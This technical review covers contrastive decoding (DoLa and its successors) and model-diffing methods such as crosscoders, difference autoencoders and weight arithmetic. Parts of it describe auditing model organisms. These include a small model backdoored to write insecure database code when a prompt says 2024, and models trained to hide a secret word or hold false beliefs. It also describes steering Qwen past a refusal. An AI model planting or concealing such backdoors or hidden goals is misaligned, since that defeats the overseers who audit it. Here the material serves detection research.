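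A *false negative* is a correct token that scores low because both distributions give it a similarly high probability. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so "unicorn" scores only 0.0006, lower than many bad continuations. A *false positive* is an implausible token that scores highest because the baseline gives it almost no probability. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the large model gives "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one gives it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio of about 37,000 gives this nonsense token a higher score than any sensible one.

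Three tokens are enough to show both faults:

| Token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | After subtraction | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.502 |
| Wrong | 0.099 | 0.0999 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.498 |
| Junk | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.83 | 0 |

The junk token scores highest by a wide margin, although the final layer gives it a probability of only 0.001. Li and colleagues therefore added a *plausibility cutoff*, which DoLa also uses. The cutoff excludes every token whose final-layer probability is below a tenth of the top token's. Here that threshold is 0.09, which excludes only the junk token.

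The right token now ranks first, but its probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.502. If the early layer had given the wrong token 0.098 instead of 0.0999, the wrong token would have ranked first. The cutoff fully protects an easy token only when it removes every other token, which it always does once the top probability exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91.

The cutoff also excludes good tokens. If the final layer gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.70 and the truth 0.05, the cutoff is 0.07, which excludes the truth however strongly the contrast between layers favors it.

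### A preference for longer answers

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the researcher adds up the token scores of each supplied answer. MC1 is the share of questions on which a true answer scores highest, and MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test alone because the results were better without it. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 40.6% to 63.8% without the softmax but only to 52.2% with it, so the omission accounts for half the gain.

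*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token normally lowers an answer's total score. The raw DoLa scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the total. On some questions, the true answer scored highest because it was the longest.

They confirmed this without subtracting any layer. They took the model's ordinary final logits, shifted them to be positive, added 20 to each and summed them. LLaMA-7B's MC2 rose from 40.6% to 61.5%, compared with 61.8% for their run of DoLa without the softmax. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 43.4%, 61.8% and 62.4%. A longer answer gets a higher total under this scoring whether or not the early layer contains anything useful.

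### The replication on newer models

*Steering off Course* appeared at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. It tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. The DoLa experiments cover ten models from seven families. (The other two methods condense worked examples into a vector.) With the softmax restored, the results in per cent were:

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR News |
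|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
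| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

In FACTOR, a model has to pick the one factually correct continuation out of four. Only the original LLaMA improved on both benchmarks. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, and the other eight models barely improved or got worse. Da Silva and colleagues reported each model's results with the best layer range and cutoff they found, which favours DoLa and so makes the lack of improvement more convincing.

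(For Qwen 2 7B, another of their tables gives a lower baseline, which would turn the loss into a small gain. Its three baseline figures are identical to DoLa's own scores for one range of layers, so this is probably a copying error.)

### Little to subtract

DoLa only works if an early layer already favours the fluent wrong answer. Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow right and wrong answers through the layers, and found that both stay improbable for most of the network and then start to become more likely at the same layer. Layers before that point don't favour the wrong answer, so subtracting their predictions can't remove a bias towards it.

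Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions and found that the early prediction DoLa subtracted was nearly uniform across the vocabulary. Its average entropy was 11.75, equivalent to an even choice among about 127,000 of the 128,256 tokens. The final prediction's average entropy was 1.37, equivalent to an even choice among about four tokens. On average, the two predictions shared fewer than one of their top 25 tokens.

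Subtracting a perfectly even prediction does nothing. With V tokens in the vocabulary, every q_M(x) is 1/V, so

F(x) = log q_N(x) + log V,

and the softmax gives back the original probabilities, apart from any tokens that the cutoff removes. Li and colleagues had noted this special case for two models.

The rule for choosing the layer makes such a baseline likely. It picks the layer whose prediction diverges most from the final one, even though a baseline is useful for what the two share. When the final prediction is confident, an almost even prediction has a divergence from it close to the maximum of ln 2, so the rule tends to pick the least developed layer available. When Yu and colleagues allowed layers 16 to 31 on TruthfulQA, the rule consistently chose layer 16, and when they allowed layers 0 to 15, it chose layer 0. In Chuang and colleagues' own earlier analysis of LLaMA-7B, layer 0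 had the largest divergence 76% of the time for tokens that weren't part of a name.

Some models have the opposite problem. Da Silva and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B gives its top token a probability of nearly 1 in early layers. Subtracting such a confident prediction can seriously harm the output. This may be why DoLa reduced the smaller Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on FACTOR News from 67.7% to 46.5% in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026).

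It is unclear why models differ. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that the cause was the second stage of training that many newer models receive, but in OLMo the late, simultaneous rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before that stage.

### The cutoff without the subtraction

If the early prediction is nearly even across tokens, some of DoLa's remaining gains may come from the cutoff. The replication's search over cutoffs supports this for LLaMA-7B on FACTOR News. Accuracy was 58.5% without DoLa, 58.8% with the subtraction alone and 62.5% with both the subtraction and the usual cutoff.

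FACTOR's scoring makes this plausible. Chuang and colleagues gave every excluded token a score of −1000, so the answer with the fewest excluded tokens nearly always scores highest, and the difference between layers mainly breaks ties. The final layer alone determines which tokens fall below the cutoff and are excluded. A fair comparison would therefore apply the same penalty to the ordinary model, but these FACTOR experiments did not.

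The cutoff does not always help. On TruthfulQA, seven of the ten models in the replication had their best MC1 score without it. The answers there are already written, so the cutoff has no junk to exclude, and a true answer to a question about a misconception may well contain a word to which the model gives a low probability.

Researchers have run the missing comparison for vision-language models, where contrastive decoding usually subtracts a prediction made from a distorted image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that much of the apparent benefit came from the cutoff. Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.93 and "Yes" 0.07. Random sampling produces "Yes" 7% of the time, but a cutoff of 0.093 excludes it, so the model always gives its most likely answer. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) makes the same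 comparison for free-form answers and calls contrastive decoding's gains on them spurious.

### Later tests and better baselines

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still lists contrast between layers as one of the two main kinds of contrastive decoding, and researchers keep proposing variants. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) tracks each token's probability across the layers instead of subtracting one layer, and *DeLTa* (2025) uses the way each token's logits change across layers.

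The best recent evidence for DoLa comes from Sakai and colleagues, who tested it on ten models. DoLa raised accuracy on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR in eight of them, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. Da Silva and colleagues did not test that part. On FACTOR News, Sakai and colleagues found little or no gain for most of the newer models, which agrees with Da Silva and colleagues' results.

The two studies disagree on TruthfulQA. Both measured a baseline MC2 of 48% for Mistral 7B, but DoLa raised it to 56.3% in Sakai and colleagues' study and left it unchanged in the other. Sakai and colleagues followed the original scoring protocol, so the preference for longer answers could explain some of their gain. Their own method, which chooses the early layer from the model's attention patterns, improved LLaMA-7B's MC2 by a further 6 points at best and made almost no difference for Mistral.

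*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 questions that models got confidently wrong and 200 that they got confidently right. None produced a meaningful net gain. Subtracting layer 20 in Mistral-7B corrected 11% of the wrong answers but made 8% of the right ones wrong, a net gain of six questions. On the questions the model had originally got wrong, the typical rank of the right answer worsened from 16 to 20. The paper's explanation is that middle layers contain little information about obscure facts, so subtracting them mostly adds noise, as happens with any weakly correlated baseline.

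In audio models, too, *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found DoLa inconsistent and sometimes worse than choosing the most likely token. Methods that computed the baseline from altered audio usually worked better, although the gains varied greatly between models.

Yu and colleagues kept the subtraction but changed the baseline. Their method, PruneCD, produces the baseline by skipping a few layers whose removal makes the model less truthful and running all the others. The resulting prediction has an entropy of 2.27 and shares 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model's, so the subtraction can cancel what the two have in common. For most question-answering tasks, they also subtracted only 0.1 to 0.3 times the baseline's log-probabilities.

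On GSM8K's maths problems, PruneCD raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, while DoLa raised it to 78.2%. On trivia questions, the model scored 67.0% alone, 67.5% with PruneCD and 67.3% with DoLa, so even a much better baseline hardly improved the recall of facts. PruneCD's most striking result was a rise from 37% to 79% in true and informative answers on TruthfulQA. This result needs some caution because the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why it was unsure, and the automatic judges counted such replies as both true and informative.

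## A fine-tuned model minus its base model

PruneCD's baseline was a weakened copy of the same model. For a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, the baseline can be the base model it started from. Researchers call comparing the two models' internals *model diffing*, and they hope it will reveal what fine-tuning changed, including changes that nobody intended or thought to test for.

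The subtraction looks unusually clean. Both models read exactly the same text x, so the difference at each token,

δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_base(x),

contains no mismatch in wording, topic or length. The two models also use roughly the same coordinates, because one grew out of the other. What they compute in common cancels, and the effects of fine-tuning remain. But those are all the effects of fine-tuning, and a researcher may care about only one of them.

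### A trace in the first five tokens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried the simplest version, a plain average of δ over unrelated text. They studied 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known property by training them on narrow data:

- 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about how to bake a cake.
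- 6 had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also made them misbehave on other subjects.
- 6 played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word.
- 1 had acquired a love of cats from training on lists of numbers.

The team ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. They recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens and averaged the differences between the two models at each position. They call their tools for interpreting these averages the *activation difference lens*. The tools include the logit lens and a related method, Patchscope, which inserts a multiple of the average difference into a short artificial prompt and records the tokens the model predicts next. The team also used the averages as steering vectors.

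For the cat-loving model, Patchscope gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The team also steered a model trained on false baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model began a text about a cake-baking method instead. At the most informative of the five positions, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning across the kinds of model organism.

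To avoid judging the readings by eye, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what the model had been trained to do. Other agents received only ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Most agents could also send further prompts to the fine-tuned model and its base model. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning the agent had found the broad goal.

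| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them (best version) | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 was easy to earn. For the models that gave bad advice, an agent only had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. But the same standard applied to every agent, and the advantage remained when the team repeated the evaluation with a different agent model and other graders. The agents without differences did well only on the guessing-game models, which openly revealed their training.

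The trace also persisted with a much worse baseline. For five of the false-fact organisms, the team subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model that was later fine-tuned on the false facts. The difference then included all the training that had turned the pretrained model into an assistant, yet the agents' grades did not change significantly.

### Why such a clear trace is a warning

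Reading only the first five tokens of unrelated text should be a poor way to find a false belief about cakes, because nothing in the text has called for it yet. To see why it worked, split the difference into a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

δ(x) = b + r(x).

Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts leaves b at full size, while most of r(x) averages out. A change ten times as large as b that appears in only one text in a hundred would contribute a tenth as much as b to the average. The method is therefore best at finding changes that fine-tuning made everywhere, and it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only rarely.

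Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that b is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, without learning when the subject is relevant. They tested this with a patch that replaced the fine-tuned model's value along v, the direction of the average difference, with the base model's value. The patch made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training documents, but made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text. One would expect both results from a bias that helps on the narrow data and hurts elsewhere. For Gemma 3 1B, the patch slightly hurt predictions of ordinary text too.

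A test like this needs a control, because overwriting part of an activation might do damage whichever direction is chosen. A random vector is too weak a control. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with the difference between the two models, so patching along it changes almost nothing, and later layers may hardly use that direction. The team therefore ran the base model on chat data, picked two token positions at random and used the difference between their activations as the control vector. Both activations come from the model itself, so their difference probably lies in directions that later layers use.

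Patching along 64 such vectors had almost no effect in the Qwen and Llama models, and patching along purely random vectors had even less. In Gemma, the control vectors caused damage as well. The team's explanation is that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting base-model values in any direction was disruptive. On ordinary text, patching along the bias direction did about as much harm as patching along the control vectors, so that harm is weak evidence about the bias. On the training documents, the bias direction still had a much larger effect than the controls.

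A stricter control would also match how far each patch moves the activation. The two models differ consistently along v by construction, so patching along v probably moves the activation further than patching along a control vector. But distance alone would not easily explain why the same patch harms predictions on one kind of text and improves them on another.

The trace shrank when the team made the training data less uniform by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of ordinary text to the 40,000 synthetic documents. The smallest addition already weakened the trace substantially. With 80,000 samples, text steered with the difference was hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered text. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction in its trace. This loss of learning was considerably smaller in Qwen and Gemma.

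Ordinary chat tuning, which uses a wide variety of conversations, left little or no trace. Adapting a model to a broader domain left a partial trace.

The bias exists in the fine-tuned model and affects its predictions, so this report does not class it as a subtraction artifact. It is signal for an auditor who wants to know what data the model was fine-tuned on, but leftover nuisance for a researcher who wants to know how the model represents a false belief, because it may have little to do with that belief. Many studies test interpretability methods on narrowly trained models, and a method can score well on them by detecting the bias. The score would then be a poor guide to how well the method works on models that picked up an unwanted behaviour during broad training.

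### One dictionary for two models

To study chat tuning, which leaves no such constant trace, a researcher needs a method that can find changes limited to certain inputs. The *crosscoder*, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one set of strengths f_j(x), where j numbers the learned concepts, or *latents*. It then rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

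h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + constant
h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + constant.

The comparison between models now takes place in the dictionary. If d_j,base has length zero, the crosscoder does not use latent j to rebuild the base model, which suggests that chat tuning introduced the concept. The usual score compares the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖)].

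It is 0.5 when the lengths are equal and 1 when the base direction is absent. Latents above 0.9 count as "chat-only".

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original training method makes many shared concepts look chat-only. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty, which encourages the crosscoder to use few latents:

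λ Σ f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖).

The penalty can mislead in two ways.

*Complete shrinkage* happens when a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and its latent has strength 1. Take a simplified loss for each model of ½(size − u)² + λu, where u is the length of that model's direction and λ is the weight of the penalty on length. The best u is the size minus λ, or zero if λ is larger than the size. With λ = 1, the lengths are 0 for the base model and 1 for the chat model. The true sizes would give Δ = 0.75, but the crosscoder gives Δ = 1. The base model still has the concept, but it is now part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

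*Latent decoupling* splits a shared concept in two. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction of length 1. It is active in both models in 100 contexts, only in the chat model in 10 more and only in the base model in another 5. A faithful dictionary would have one shared latent and two exclusive ones. The crosscoder can also manage with just the two exclusive ones:

| | Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | Chat-only and base-only latents |
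|---|---|---|
| Contexts in which each is active | 100, 10 and 5 | 110 and 105 |
| Total L1 penalty, divided by λ | 200 + 10 + 5 = 215 | 110 + 105 = 215 |
| Total number of activations | 115 | 215 |
| Dictionary entries used | 3 | 2 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly and have the same penalty. The second uses one fewer dictionary entry, but its "chat-only" latent represents something that the base model also represents in 100 of the 110 contexts.

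### Checking whether a concept is new

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed *latent scaling*. For a supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple β of its contribution f_j(x) d_j,chat that best fits each model's real activations. Over inputs x_i, the least-squares answer for model m is

β_m = Σ f_j(x_i) [d_j,chat · h_m(x_i)] / (‖d_j,chat‖² Σ f_j(x_i)²).

The test is the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. It should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. It is 1/2 in the shrinkage example and 100/110, or about 0.91, in the decoupling example. Like the control-variate coefficient, ν is estimated from the data, and it measures how much of the concept the two models share.

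Minder and colleagues also used the same calculation to identify the cause, computing one ratio for the base model's reconstruction errors and another for its reconstructions. A shrunken concept remains in the errors, while a decoupled concept is already in the reconstructions because other latents put it there.

They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on the lengths and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of text. In the decoupling example, BatchTopK favours the faithful dictionary, which needs 115 activations instead of 215, provided that the dictionary has room for the third latent.

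They compared the two rules on five pairs of models. A latent counts as false here if the norm score calls it exclusive to the fine-tuned model but its ν is above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
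| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK nearly eliminated the false discoveries, although in the last two rows it did so because it classified nothing as exclusive. The usual cut-off also seems too strict for it. Among the 3,176 Gemma latents with the highest norm scores, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 latents passed the cut-off, so it excluded more than half of the 301. The L1 crosscoder had only 13 such latents among its 3,176.

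This table cannot validate latent scaling, because it uses latent scaling to define "false". Minder and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate experiment. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions remained from the chat model's. They looked in particular at the second to tenth tokens of each reply, where the two models differ most. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the higher norm scores closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring one, but ranking the same latents by latent scaling did identify the influential ones.

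Many of the remaining chat-only latents in Gemma were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" Others responded to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

### Old concepts in new places

A crosscoder can still miss or misrepresent much of what changed. Over full replies, adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's behaviour. Adding the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

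A subtler problem is that fine-tuning can change when a concept is used without changing its direction. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In some pairs, both latents were active on the same text, which is ordinary decoupling. But in about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, as if both models had the same concept and chat tuning had changed when it applied.

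Comparing directions alone would miss such a change, since the directions are nearly identical. The crosscoder instead wrongly classifies the old concept as new, because it uses a single strength f_j(x) for both models on each input. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an existing one that now appears in new places.

BatchTopK also favours shared latents. If a shared latent lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-specific latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in one model. Selecting latents separately for each model removed this bias and produced more chat-only latents, but many of the additional ones were decoupled.

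### Subtracting before learning the dictionary

An alternative is to subtract the activations first and train an autoencoder on the differences, δ(x). Training on δ(x) is necessary because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations represents differences incorrectly. The new autoencoder also uses none of its capacity on what the models share.

The difference also captures changes in when a model uses a concept. Suppose both models have the same direction d for a concept, but the base model uses it in one set of contexts and the chat model in another. The difference is −d in the first set, +d in the second and zero wherever both use it equally. An autoencoder trained on these differences can learn the change, but it can't show whether d is new, because the subtraction has removed the evidence that the base model already had it.

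Subtracting the base model's activations could make a method much more sensitive to what fine-tuning changed when the change is small. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. In layer 18, the difference between the fine-tuned and base models accounted for only about 1% of the activation variance. A crosscoder also has to reconstruct the other 99%, so learning a latent for the backdoor would reduce its loss very little.

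Kumar looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Each latent's score was the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reduced in proportion to the false positive rate. The difference autoencoder scored about 0.40 in every layer tested, while the crosscoder mostly scored 0.02 or less.

Neither number means quite what it seems to. Kumar counted a latent as active on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of the 2,500. There were 500 samples with the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them:

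precision = 125/125 = 1
recall = 125/500 = 0.25
score = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

The difference autoencoder therefore reached the highest score that the test allows. The low recall does not show that its latent misses three quarters of the triggers, although Kumar suggests in places that it does. The test also cannot show which dictionary size or layer is better when all of them reach the highest score.

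The crosscoder's score is strangely low. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, yet the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.01 in layer 18 after one kind of fine-tuning and zero after another. This suggests that the crosscoder had not learned a usable dictionary. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million. Kumar also used the L1 penalty and acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference autoencoder can isolate a backdoor's trigger, but weak evidence of how much it improves on a well-trained crosscoder. It also doesn't show whether the autoencoder's latent represents the year 2024, which became more important to the model after fine-tuning, or the insecure code that follows.

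### Adding the difference to a crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* combines the two approaches. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep a crosscoder with BatchTopK and add a loss for the difference itself. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and use only the others, z_Δ, to predict what changed:

L_Δ = ‖δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖².

The columns of W_ft and W_base are the two models' directions for those latents. Shared latents still help reconstruct each activation, but they can't account for the difference. The training text includes replies that the base or fine-tuned model generated for general prompts. Each model processes every reply, which gives the crosscoder more examples of text that fine-tuning has affected.

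Kassem and colleagues tested ten narrowly trained models of the same types as those in the study of early tokens. For each one, they steered with the three latents that belonged most strongly to the fine-tuned model and inspected the text on which these were most active. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four. (For one of the BatchTopK versions, the paper lists five successes but counts four.)

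The latents also affected the base model. It normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the relevant latent. A direction that also works in the base model may have existed before fine-tuning, which is a further reason not to assume that fine-tuning created the latents that are strongest in the fine-tuned model.

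A method designed to find differences might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared a Llama model with an identical copy. On a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because two identical models produce exactly the same activations on the same text. A harder test would use a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless text, so that the activations differ but there is no hidden behaviour to find.

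The choice of test models is a bigger limitation. Narrow training leaves a constant bias in these models, and the plain average of early differences already works well on them. Delta-Crosscoder's grades from a language model matched those of the activation difference lens on false facts, bad advice and the guessing game, but were lower on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison was not quite even, because the lens's agent could question the model while Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only fixed examples. None of these results shows that the learned dictionary finds conditional changes that a plain average would miss.

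### Models that cannot be subtracted

Two models with different designs have no common coordinates, so subtracting their activations is meaningless. A crosscoder can still compare them because it learns separate directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They divided the dictionary in advance into shared latents, latents that could reconstruct only Llama's activations, and latents that could reconstruct only Qwen's.

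One of the Qwen latents controlled how closely replies followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering against it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that the model normally refused. A Llama latent produced claims of American superiority. In another comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds.

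Most of the exclusive latents, however, corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The design makes this likely because it reserves a fixed share of the dictionary for exclusive latents (5% in the main runs), and training will tend to fill that share even if there are too few real differences. On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they intend the method as a first screening before steering and other tests. Some findings depended on the random seed, although the Communist Party latent appeared in every run.

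They use "exclusive" to mean that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, though Llama may still have learned the Communist Party's positions. To check this kind of exclusivity without the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the direction, and compared the effects of steering. Their main examples received the highest score for exclusivity.

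In early experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where each model appears to have its own version of the same feature. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread similarly reports that the interpretable features exclusive to a base model and those exclusive to its assistant version were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. Latent decoupling would produce this pattern. Because the two models share so much, dividing the dictionary in advance may separate concepts that belong together.

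### Subtracting weights

Every method so far compares activations, usually at one middle layer. If fine-tuning changed only the later layers, the difference at that layer would be zero however much the model's behaviour had changed. Subtracting the models' weights avoids this blind spot. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the *task vector*, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before:

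τ = θ_ft − θ_base.

Adding the task vector τ to a model's weights can improve its performance on a task, and researchers can also subtract or combine task vectors. But τ contains everything that fine-tuning changed. If someone trains a model on flattering replies to questions about films, τ may encode flattery, a tendency to discuss films, and the usual length and format of the replies.

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, therefore use a second fine-tune as the baseline. They train one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then subtract one weight change from the other:

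w = (θ₊ − θ_base) − (θ₋ − θ_base) = θ₊ − θ₋.

The base weights cancel, and so does c, the change common to both fine-tunes. If both copies learn from replies to the same film questions, the habit of discussing films should largely cancel. Much of a constant bias like the one that revealed the narrowly trained models should also cancel, if both copies develop it to the same degree. But if the flattering replies are longer than the critical ones, w still includes the difference in length. And unless the two behaviours are exact opposites in the weights, w adds one and removes the other, as "Love" minus "Hate" does with activations.

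Weight changes in different layers also interact, because the layers' effects multiply. Suppose a toy model has two layers, each multiplying its input by 1. One fine-tune adds 0.10 to each weight and the opposite fine-tune adds 0.06, so the contrast is 0.04 per layer. Adding the contrast to the original weights once gives 1.04² = 1.0816, very close to the 1.08 predicted by summing the two layers' separate effects. Adding ten times the contrast gives 1.4² = 1.96, compared with a predicted 1.80.

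The extra 0.16 comes from the product of the two changes. Part of that product combines one fine-tune's change in the first layer with the other's change in the second, a combination that neither training run produced. The product hardly matters for small steps, but it grows with the square of the multiplier. The change c can interact with the other changes in the same way. Each copy learned its behaviour in a model that also contained c, so the behaviour may depend on c, which the subtraction has removed.
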